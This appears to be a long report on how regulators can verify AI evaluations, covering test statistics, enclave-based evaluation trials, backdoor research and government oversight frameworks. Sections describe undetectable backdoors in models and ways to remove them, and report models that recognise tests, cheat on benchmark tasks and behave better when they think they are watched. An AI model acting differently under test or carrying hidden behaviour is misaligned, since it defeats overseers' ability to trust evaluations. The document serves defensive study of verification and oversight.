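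The protocol doesn't fix the problem for certificates of differential privacy, some of which also failed in Luck and colleagues' study. Those certificates concern how the developer trained the model, and the developer has to choose the training data, so the regulator can't draw a fresh sample. People could sign their own records to stop a developer from making up data, but nobody has yet worked out an efficient and secure way to do this.

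### Why a test wears out

By the end of step 3, the developer has seen the questions. If the regulator uses them again next year, the new model may depend on them, and Hoeffding's bound no longer applies, no matter how many questions there are. A public benchmark has this problem from the start.

A developer that never sees the questions can still learn from its results. It could submit one version after another until one passes by luck. If it chooses 100 versions in advance, each with up to a 1% chance of an overstated score, the chance that at least one score is overstated could be as high as 63% if the errors are independent. Without assuming independence, the upper bound is the sum of the individual chances, which is 100% and so rules nothing out.

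Secrecy makes reuse possible, at a price that the regulator can calculate. Suppose an enclave keeps the questions secret and releases only "pass" or "fail". The developer submits one version, then chooses the next in the light of the verdict, and so on for ten rounds. Its choices can branch in two after each verdict, so there are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 versions that it might ever submit. The test has to be accurate for all of them:

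*n* = ln(100 × 1,023) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 14,400

One secret set of 14,400 questions can therefore replace ten fresh sets of 5,760 each. The saving disappears if the enclave also releases exact scores or examples of wrong answers, because each extra detail gives the developer more ways to adapt.

Otherwise, the regulator has to keep collecting new questions or audit the model on real users' requests. Two of the three schemes that withstood Luck and colleagues' scrutiny keep checking the model on real requests while it is in use.

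### Letting two rivals do the marking

All these calculations assume that someone knows the right answers, which are sometimes expensive to obtain. To check a model's prediction of how two proteins interact, a laboratory may have to make and purify the proteins and then image them with an electron microscope, which no regulator could do 5,760 times.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026; first released in October 2025) shows how a regulator could compare two models by running only one such experiment itself. The method needs two powerful provers with opposing interests, such as two companies that each want their own model to win, and at least one of them has to be honest.

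The regulator looks only at inputs on which the two models disagree, since neither gains an advantage where they agree. Such inputs may be extremely rare, so the provers help to find them, using a protocol that lets the regulator confirm that the sample is random. Both provers then report the right answer for each input. If their answers differ, the regulator picks one of the disputed inputs and does the experiment itself. The result shows which prover was wrong, and the regulator accepts the other's answers for everything else.

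When every input is equally likely and answers are simply right or wrong, the guarantee is

error of the chosen model ≤ (1 + *ε*) × error of the better model

except with a small probability that the regulator can set in advance. If the better model is wrong on 1% of inputs and *ε* is 0.1, the regulator ends up with a model that is wrong on at most 1.1%. For other distributions of inputs and other ways of measuring error, the factor is 3 + *ε*, so the limit would be 3.1%. With a single prover, a comparable result would require the regulator to look up the right answer for almost every possible input.

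In the worst case, the provers' work grows exponentially with the length of the input. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol can avoid this when the provers can only query the models. For provers that can see inside the models, the argument relies on problems such as 3-SAT being hard. October's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis weakens that argument, though it doesn't make 3-SAT easy.

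A regulator can avoid most of the work by tolerating a little more error. If it accepts an extra percentage point of error on top of the factor of 1.1, the provers need on the order of 10,000 sampled inputs and 100 right answers between them. This looks practical for choosing between two suppliers. But the result only ranks the models, so the better one may still be unfit for use. The two companies might also prefer to collude, for instance by agreeing to hide a fault that both models share.

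### Behaviour that sampling misses

A random test estimates averages well but is poor at finding rare failures. Suppose a model answers all 5,760 test questions safely. The regulator can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.08% of such questions, but a service with a million requests a day could still fail nearly 800 times daily.

A deliberate fault can be far rarer than an accidental one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours are practically impossible to find by querying a model, and in certain cases even by examining its weights.

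A regulator with only an ordinary account can therefore estimate how a model handles typical requests, but it can't certify that the model has no hidden behaviour. Asking more questions doesn't help, and neither does a proof that every answer came from the committed weights, since any hidden behaviour would be in those weights.

Later research weakens this conclusion in special cases. One approach is to remove a hidden behaviour without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers to a few secret questions. To work out 30 + 12, the user picks a random number, say 7, asks the program for 30 + 7 and 12 − 7, and adds the results. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, because whoever planted the fault can't predict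 which sums the program will receive.

This method needs only queries, but it relies on the right answers following a simple pattern. The researchers have proved that it works for tasks that are close to linear formulas, polynomials and a few other simple functions. Nobody knows how to break up a request for medical advice in the same way.

A defender who has the model's weights can sometimes check each request as it arrives to see whether it will set off hidden behaviour. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is feasible for types of model that are easy to learn from examples, if the attacker can't choose which input will be the trigger. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient check works for every program of moderate size, because a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it doesn't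 help.

The most recent result, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), concerns hidden behaviour that enters a model only through the labels of its training examples. It proves that a checker with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can work out what triggers the behaviour. Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights were consistent with this. The result is reassuring about outsiders who tamper with training data, but much less so about a dishonest developer, who can also edit the weights directly or interfere with the randomness in training. The checker also still has to obtain examples that trigger the behaviour.

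### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently under test without anyone planning it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well AI models recognise tests. They showed 12 models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored highest among its own. In a 2025 study that Li and colleagues build on, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, although the two studies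 used different transcripts. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that knowledge, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed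 the results a lot. The right explanation and a wrong one moved the results in opposite directions.

Newer models may react more strongly to being told they are being tested. In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported the effect of adding one line to a task on which models tend to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and the author calls it tentative.

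Anthropic's own audits provide similar evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 had privately treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. But Anthropic didn't report whether the choices became better or worse, which is what a regulator would most need to know. It had investigated this in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, by suppressing the internal signals of test awareness. *Claude Opus 4.6* (thezvi) reports that some kinds of misbehaviour then increased modestly, including cooperation with harmful instructions.

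A proof of correct execution can't show that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request when the prompt looks like a test and complies when it looks real. The two prompts are different inputs, so the developer can honestly prove that the model produced both replies. An enclave would attest to both, and recomputation would reproduce both. Hoeffding's bound doesn't help either, because it covers only new questions from the same source as the test, and real prompts differ from those in a way that changes the model's replies.

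The best remedy is for a regulator to pick logged requests at random and grade the replies that the public received. The regulator would pick the requests after the model had replied, so the model couldn't have handled them differently from the rest, and the bound would apply to the service as people used it in that period. The grading would have to take place in an enclave or under similar protection, since the requests are customers' conversations.

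Logs can't show how a model would respond to an opportunity that hasn't come up yet, such as a first chance to help with a serious attack. Someone has to stage the situation, and the regulator should ask for evidence of how the model behaves when its awareness of being tested is suppressed. Suppressing it requires access to the model's internal activity, so a developer that wants to keep its weights secret would have to run the experiment itself or allow it to be run inside an enclave. Without such evidence, an evaluator may have to withhold judgement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

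## Trials between developers and government institutes

To study a secret model inside an enclave, an institute needs working hardware and an agreement with the developer on exactly what will run. The lawyers and security staff on both sides also have to accept the arrangement. Three trials between 2024 and 2026 tested parts of this process. Government institutes took part in two of them, but only one involved a model that its developer wanted to keep secret.

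Two of the trials used PySyft, open-source software that lets one organisation run code on another's data without receiving the data. The nonprofit OpenMined has developed it since 2017. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists practical problems that academic research on privacy has mostly overlooked. For example, two organisations have to connect their systems without opening new holes in either firewall, and keep those systems working together when one organisation updates its software before the other.

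Earlier trials of PySyft involved social media platforms. In 2022 and 2023, the Christchurch Call, a group of governments and technology companies formed after the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, backed trials in which outside researchers studied platforms' recommendation algorithms without receiving users' data. Nearly all the confidential information in those trials belonged to the platforms. An AI evaluation is harder to arrange because the evaluator also has information to protect.

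### A rehearsal with GPT-2

In 2024, OpenMined rehearsed an evaluation with Anthropic and staff from the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe using the public model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's secret test material. The enclave ran on an H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

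1. Anthropic and the institute each set up a server to hold their own file. Each also provided a mock version, an invented file in the same format as the real one.
2. A researcher used the mock files to write and try out the evaluation code.
3. The researcher submitted the code, with rules about which files it could use, how it could run and who would receive the results.
4. Both organisations reviewed the code and the rules. They could also check the enclave's attestation before approving.
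5. The servers sent the real files to the enclave through an encrypted channel. The enclave ran the code, released the results to the researcher and shut down.

Code written for a file the programmer has not seen often fails at first, perhaps because of something as small as a wrong column name. Without the mock files, each correction could have required another round of approval.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent the rest of the time writing, reviewing and approving.

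Trask and colleagues considered this the main finding. They thought that ordinary engineering could shorten the 71 seconds, since the enclave slows a graphics chip by less than 5%. It was much less clear whether two organisations with different ideas of what is confidential could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement. The organisations managed it, but participants found that the process exposed them to a lot of technical detail. They wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows users that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

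Reviewing the code takes about as long for 5,000 questions as for five, so half an hour of staff time would be very little for a test with thousands of questions. But a real evaluation would probably need a much longer review, because the participants in 2024 were approving a simple program and nobody would have got into trouble if GPT-2 had leaked. The 28 minutes also exclude the time each organisation took to get permission to join the trial. And the researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company would want to hide in a real test.

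### Gemini and the unseen prompts

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first evaluation of a "proprietary, frontier class" model in which neither side saw the other's material. "Frontier class" is a generous label for the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was the cheapest in its family and had been generally available for about a year, but Google does keep its weights secret.

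Two organisations tested it separately. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

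*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) gives the technical details, mostly for AVERI's test. The model ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud, on a machine protected by Intel's TDX. The paper doesn't report the number of prompts or the running time, and its overhead figure of less than 5% comes from NVIDIA's earlier measurements. The government institute's test is less documented, so other governments can learn only a little from it.

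Google couldn't see the prompts or the replies, and AVERI couldn't see the weights. AVERI decrypted the replies, and its own staff graded them. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few small-scale figures, and nobody published a safety score.

AVERI graded the replies outside the enclave, so attestation doesn't cover the grades. A regulator that did its own grading could accept this, but a second government that wanted to rely on the result would have to trust the regulator's graders or ask to see the replies.

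### Approving code without reading it

In the 2024 rehearsal, both sides could read all the evaluation code. The code that runs a commercial model may contain trade secrets, and the evaluator may want to hide its grading method. But if the evaluator can't read the developer's code, it needs some other assurance that the code won't send the evaluator's questions to the developer.

Trask and colleagues propose getting this assurance by checking which basic operations the code uses. Even an original model consists largely of steps such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers. Public software libraries provide these operations, and anyone can confirm that they don't open a network connection. A developer can therefore hide parts of its code if those parts use only operations on an agreed list. A tool called syft-restrict checks this and reports the result to the evaluator.

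This rule protects the evaluator better than the developer. If the enclave sends its results to the evaluator, hidden grading code could steal the weights without a network connection by returning them as "results". Trask and colleagues would also exclude operations that leak the developer's intellectual property, but whether an operation such as copying a table of numbers is a leak depends on the program. A strict limit on the size and form of the results, as in the "auditor in a box" design, seems a better safeguard.

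The Gemini trial applied the idea only in part. Google's software contains its own versions of some operations, and replacing them with public ones would have taken more engineering work than the project allowed for. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect or restrict all the code that handled its prompts. Google told AVERI about this limitation beforehand, and AVERI accepted it.

### What still depended on Google

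AVERI also had to rely on Google for the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build requires a private signing key as an input, so nobody else can produce an identical copy and compare the hashes. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is secure unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. Cloud providers usually have little reason to steal a customer's data, but here the cloud provider, Google, was also the developer under test. The argument also depends on the provider being unable to read the data even by physically inspecting the machine's memory. Researchers demonstrated physical attacks on Intel's and AMD's enclaves in 2025 that contradict this, and Google has physical access to its own machines.

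The arrangement therefore protects the questions much better against accidental exposure than against a determined developer. Accidental exposure is still worth preventing, because prompts sent through an ordinary API could end up in a later training set.

An institute with classified questions should probably ask for a host other than Google. PySyft makes this possible because the party that sets up the enclave has no special power except to switch it off. The institute could rent a machine from a cloud company with no stake in the result, much as the 2024 trial used Microsoft's cloud. Google would then have to accept more risk to its weights, which it might refuse to do for its best models.

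Most of the evidence about the trial comes from people who took part in it. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the lead author lists both Google and OpenMined. Google was also one of OpenMined's early funders. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of several companies' models, including Google DeepMind's. The participants were open about the trial's weaknesses, which makes their account more credible. A government would still want its own security staff to examine the system before trusting it with secrets.

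The trial also supports the main finding from 2024. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review have replaced the cost of computing as the main obstacle to such evaluations. They still want an equivalent of the lock icon that browsers use to mark encrypted connections. They don't say how long the negotiations took, so another institute can't use the trial to plan its own schedule.

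### Access to the model's internals

The PySyft trials involved sending prompts to a model and collecting its replies. Some questions need deeper access. For example, researchers may have to suppress signals inside a model to find out how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. In June 2026, Tinfoil reported a trial showing that software for this kind of work can run in an enclave.

Tinfoil, which sells enclave services and so has a commercial interest in the result, worked with Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank that studies AI policy. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) call the enclave that the auditor and the developer share a "verifiable clean room". Pour Demain's design would let the auditor record and alter the model's internal activity, while controls restrict and monitor the data leaving the enclave.

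The trial used GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 chips. Anyone can download GLM-5.1, so it only stood in for a secret model. Pour Demain recorded the model's activity with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, but the institute did not take part in the trial.

With vllm-lens attached, the enclave made GLM-5.1 about 33% slower, compared with 7% in normal use. The enclave slows the model by encrypting traffic between the main processor and the graphics chips. Producing one token takes hundreds of operations, which the software normally records once so that the graphics chip can replay them on a single instruction. But vllm-lens has to copy out data as each layer runs, which a replay doesn't allow, so the processor must send every instruction separately over the encrypted link.

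| | Without enclave | With enclave | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use, with replay | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| No replay, no vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| No replay, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Turning off replay accounts for most of the enclave's overhead, and even without an enclave, it makes the model about 3.5 times slower. This overhead is usually acceptable in an evaluation, which runs once on a limited set of prompts. McCann-Sayles and Verma also suggest turning off replay only for the layers the auditor wants to study.

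Secrecy is a bigger worry than speed, because a model's internal activity reveals far more about its weights than its replies do. Suppose one step in a model multiplies 4,096 numbers by a secret table of weights. An auditor who took away the exact inputs and outputs of that step for about 4,096 tokens could usually solve for the whole table with school algebra. A developer would want evidence that the controls on outgoing data can stop an auditor who is trying to evade them. The trial couldn't provide much such evidence, because the weights were already public and nobody had a reason to steal them.

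McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that even the size of a model can be confidential. The Gemini trial revealed a little about the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google loaded uncompressed weights onto a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model has at most 40 billion weights if each weight takes up two bytes and the whole model was on the chip.

### The American research agreement

The US government has started work on the same problem but has not yet announced a trial like Singapore's. In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the two will jointly research evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. OpenMined contributes PySyft and its later software. The results are meant to inform NIST's voluntary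 standards and advice on best practice. Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory can provide staff and equipment but no money.

The announcement does not name a developer, model or deadline. Its examples are about AI's effects at work, such as productivity gains, so the first studies may protect employers' data rather than a developer's weights. A trial that used OpenMined's software with the models developers already give CAISI to test would be more useful to other governments than another test run with public files.

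### Conditions that the trials left out

| Trial | Model and test material | Model size | Who ran the hardware | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and UK institute, 2024 | Both stand-ins | GPT-2, at least 124 million weights | Microsoft's cloud | UK AI Safety Institute |
| Tinfoil and Pour Demain, June 2026 | Stand-in model | About 744 billion weights | Tinfoil's platform | None |
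| AVERI and Google, August 2026 | Both real | Undisclosed, fits on one H100 | Google's cloud | None |
| Singapore and Google, August 2026 | Both real | Same model | Google's cloud | Singapore AI Safety Institute |

In all of these trials, everyone wanted the test to succeed, and no developer was trying to mislead the evaluator. For example, Google supplied the weights for the Gemini tests, and under the published design the evaluator cannot confirm that the public service uses the same ones. As an easy first check, the evaluator could compare the replies that the enclave and the public service give to a few hundred harmless prompts, which wouldn't expose the secret questions.

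A better trial would include deliberate cheating. The developer could appoint a team to swap in a compressed model, for example, or hide a network connection in the approved code, without telling the reviewers which trick to expect. If the reviewers missed it, the institute would find out before anything depended on the result. Companies already test their own security in much the same way.

The results also had no legal consequences. AVERI could reasonably accept code it hadn't inspected, because the worst outcome was a disappointing trial. A regulator that wanted to fine a company, or keep a model off the market, would have to defend that decision against the company's lawyers. The power to switch off the enclave would also matter more, because a company hosting the test could stop it when the replies started to look bad. The rules would have to treat an unexplained shutdown as a failure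 or require a new test on another machine.

The trials with real secrets also did not include the most demanding models. Trask and colleagues name clusters as the next step. They also speculate that an enclave could help contain an advanced model during a test of its hacking skills. If the model tampered with its surroundings, they suggest, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. This would require continuous checks in addition to the usual measurement at start-up. The idea would need testing with a model that is good at breaking into computers before anyone could rely on it.

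All three trials examined finished models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in July 2026 that such behaviour can appear partway through training and become hidden before release. MINT Research reports that Apollo wants outside evaluators to examine intermediate versions of a model, its training data and the developer's response to warning signs. An enclave could also hold that material, but the developer would have to reveal much more of it for the evaluator to learn anything, and the two sides would have much more to negotiate.

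## What governments need before they can rely on the evidence

Little was at stake in the trials, but a government may use such evidence to decide whether to buy a model, fine its developer or sign a treaty about it. How strong the evidence must be depends on who is checking, because a purchasing agency, a regulator, an intelligence service and a rival state worry about different kinds of cheating and trust different people.

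### An agency buying a system

An agency that buys an AI service mainly needs to confirm that the supplier still runs the model the agency chose, that the model earned its advertised scores, and that the supplier handles the agency's data as promised. The most likely deception is commercial, such as a switch to a cheaper copy of the model. The agency can usually trust the chip maker and an independent cloud company, since neither gains much by helping a supplier cheat on one contract. If a check fails, the agency can often change supplier without having to prove fraud.

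Cheap methods are enough to check that a supplier is still running the agreed model. The contract can include a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, the supplier can attach enclave attestation reports to its replies, and the agency can resend a few hundred saved prompts every month to see whether the answers have changed. Zero-knowledge proofs would be worth the expense mainly where the supplier owns the hardware and the agency has reason to doubt it.

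Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety work at NIST, thinks federal purchasing is the fastest way to bring such evidence into use. Taylor (2026) proposes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that agencies require each system to come with a record of what the tester checked, by what method and with what margin of uncertainty. The model is FIPS 140, a US standard for hardware and software that perform encryption. NIST has run a validation programme for it since 1995, and manufacturers submit their products because federal agencies won't otherwise buy them for sensitive work.

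Taylor wants the tests to be public. The usual objection is that this shows developers what to evade, and Taylor replies that the algorithms protecting federal systems are public too. The comparison only partly works, because a test question loses its value once a developer has trained on it. Publishing an encryption algorithm does little harm because its security lies in a secret key. An agency could publish its method and marking rules but draw new questions after the supplier has committed to a model.

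Some agencies will run the model on their own machines, which makes its identity much easier to check. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) mentions agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on the Department of War's classified networks. Where the department controls the servers, its staff can hash the weights as the software loads them. However, this arrangement is riskier for the supplier, because its weights are held on government premises.

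### A domestic regulator

A company can profit from deceiving its regulator and will probably contest an unfavourable finding in court. The regulator needs to know whether the company falls under the law, whether its published safety results are true, and whether the public gets the model that produced them. The regulator can reasonably trust a chip maker in a friendly country, but shouldn't trust an enclave in the company's own data centre without inspecting the building. Unlike a customer, it can demand documents, question staff and punish lies, so it doesn't need a proof of everything.

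The best approach combines enclave reports on every public reply, proofs or reruns for a random sample of those replies, and secret tests at a site that both sides can inspect. Current rules require very little of this.

| Rule | What the company has to provide | Who checks from outside |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | Nobody is required to, but the report must say how far outside evaluators took part |
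| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same framework and report | As in California, with a new state office that can make detailed rules |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Evaluations, risk assessments and technical documents for the most capable models | The EU's AI Office can test a model, and the code asks for outside evaluators in most cases |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls and a team that checks them | An auditor whom the company hires |
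| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Early access to models with advanced hacking skills | The National Security Agency and other agencies |

These rules neither name nor forbid zero-knowledge proofs or attested test results as evidence that a company complies. A company could offer such evidence today, and the regulator would have to decide how much to rely on it.

The EU comes closest to mentioning the technology. The AI Act's recitals refer to cryptographic methods, but only for tracing where content came from. The code of practice lists attested enclaves as a security measure for protecting unreleased weights. The Act also lets the AI Office examine a model through an API or other technical means, including source code, which seems broad enough to cover an evaluation inside an enclave. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* argues that zero-knowledge proofs could also meet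 the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, whose suppliers must provide evidence of robustness and human oversight but may not want to disclose their models.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with revenue above $500 million must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require them to use any.

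Technical evidence could still matter under three of the law's provisions. One bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company wrongly says that its public model is the one it tested. The company would find it harder to argue that the statement was reasonable if comparing the two models' hashes would have exposed the mistake.

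California lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but requires them to keep the full versions for five years. The rule gives outsiders no way to confirm, in the fifth year, that the full version is the original. If the company published a cryptographic commitment to the full document alongside the redacted one, the state could check this in a few seconds. This would be an easy place for California to start, since the method needs no new research and works for any kind of document.

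Under the third provision, California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the law's definitions each year from 2027, and it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. At present they mostly can't, because the threshold of 10²⁶ operations depends on the developer's own count, and nobody has yet built a proof of training that works at that size.

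California and New York both considered compulsory audits and dropped them. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 required annual third-party audits, but only from 2030, to give a young industry time to grow. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's bill also began with an audit requirement, and that neither final law has one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

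Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without strong third-party verification, California may enforce SB 53 only in egregious cases. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful, describing the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies gain the means to verify what the companies say. But it also says that California has to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, so those means of verification are still mostly planned.

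New York may be able to move faster. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the new office will sit in the state's Department of Financial Services and have authority to make rules. It could perhaps use that authority to specify a format for commitments without new legislation.

#### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duty, although President Trump called it morally binding.

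*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and put minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish. The order of the dates is also awkward, because each company may choose its auditor and agree on the scope of the work a month before anyone has settled the standards the auditor will check.

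Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules on auditors, partly because careful firms will otherwise lose work to careless ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Both authors work in the audit business and have a commercial interest in the answer (Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance), but they are probably right that a company that chooses and pays its own auditor will be tempted to pick a lenient one.

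An auditor can ask for technical evidence without a new law. Its contract could require the company to commit to each model it releases and to let the auditor sample logged replies at random. The accord also covers whether controls are working. Formal verification could partly establish this for ordinary software, such as the code that restricts access to the weights.

### A national-security evaluator

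Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process as a compulsory licence.

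A government evaluator needs to know the model's full capabilities and whether the company later releases the same model. One with guarded buildings, security-cleared staff and its own cryptographers can accept an American chip in a room it controls, but it can't let the developer see its test questions. The best arrangement is therefore to run the tests in a government facility, with the weights encrypted so that only a secure enclave there can decrypt them.

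This arrangement is riskier for the developer. Researchers with physical access to the machine have broken the leading enclaves, and an intelligence agency could do the same. The order promises to protect developers' intellectual property and guard against insiders, but it doesn't specify how. A developer would rely on the law and the agency's reputation at least as much as on the chip.

Matching the tested model to the released one is also harder than in the opening case. Developers often give government testers a version with weaker safeguards. Its weights differ from the public version's, so the two commitments won't match even if everyone is honest. The developer could apply the final safety training inside an enclave, which would sign a report linking the hash of the tested weights to the hash of the released ones. If that is impractical for a very large model, the agency has to test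 both versions.

Classified questions bring further practical problems:

- Anyone who approves the test code may learn what the test is about, so the developer needs employees with clearances.
- Some systems check an attestation by contacting the manufacturer's servers, which a sealed network can't do. Staff have to carry in the certificates and the lists of known flaws, and keep them current.
- A score can itself be classified, because it may show what the government considers dangerous. The agency has to decide in advance what the enclave may release, and to whom.
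- Equipment that has held classified questions usually can't go back to an ordinary data centre.

#### Who checks the evaluator

Critics of the order mostly worry about the government's side of the process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch errors. It suggests adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and the developers don't fund them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the administration to publish the framework.

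Commitments could help here without revealing the tests. The NSA could publish a commitment to its questions and threshold before it examined any models. A congressional committee or an inspector general with clearance could later open the commitment and confirm that the agency had held every developer to the same standard. This would catch favouritism, but the independent assessors would still have to read the questions to judge whether the threshold was sensible.

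### A rival state

Everything so far assumes that the verifier trusts someone who makes or guards the hardware. Rival states can't assume this. China wouldn't trust attestation keys that an American chip maker controls, and the United States wouldn't trust the same chips in a Chinese data centre, where the state would have unlimited time to tamper with them unobserved. Using Huawei's chips instead would reverse the problem, because the United States wouldn't trust keys that Huawei controls and China wouldn't trust the chips in an American data centre.

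*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that inspectors can't verify the whole structure of an advanced chip after manufacture without destroying the chip. A government that added a new checking circuit would also have to convince the other side that the circuit did nothing else.

Harack and colleagues propose moving the evidence off the AI chip. Simple devices would record commitments to all network traffic, much as in MIRI's 2026 proposal to tap a data centre's wires. These devices don't need the newest manufacturing methods, so two states could make them together in an older type of factory. The states would also build and guard a neutral data centre, which would check the data behind selected commitments and report only the result.

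The two states could also take apart a random sample of the finished devices and install the rest. If one side had tampered with 10% of the devices, examining 30 would give about a 96% chance of finding at least one that had been altered. Sampling is much less likely to catch tampering with a single device, so each data centre would need several devices from different batches.

#### Memory and power

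Traffic logs don't show what a chip does between messages. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report from two MIRI researchers, suggests that a secure processor next to each chip could save copies of the chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the declared work.

Another method from computer security checks memory by filling it. Suppose a chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and its declared job uses 50.

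1. The verifier sends 29 gigabytes of random numbers, which the chip has to store because random numbers can't be compressed.
2. It then sends a fresh random value and asks for a hash of that value and everything in memory.
3. The chip has to answer within a strict time limit. An H100 can read 29 gigabytes from its own memory in about a hundredth of a second, while fetching them from the main processor's memory takes about half a second.

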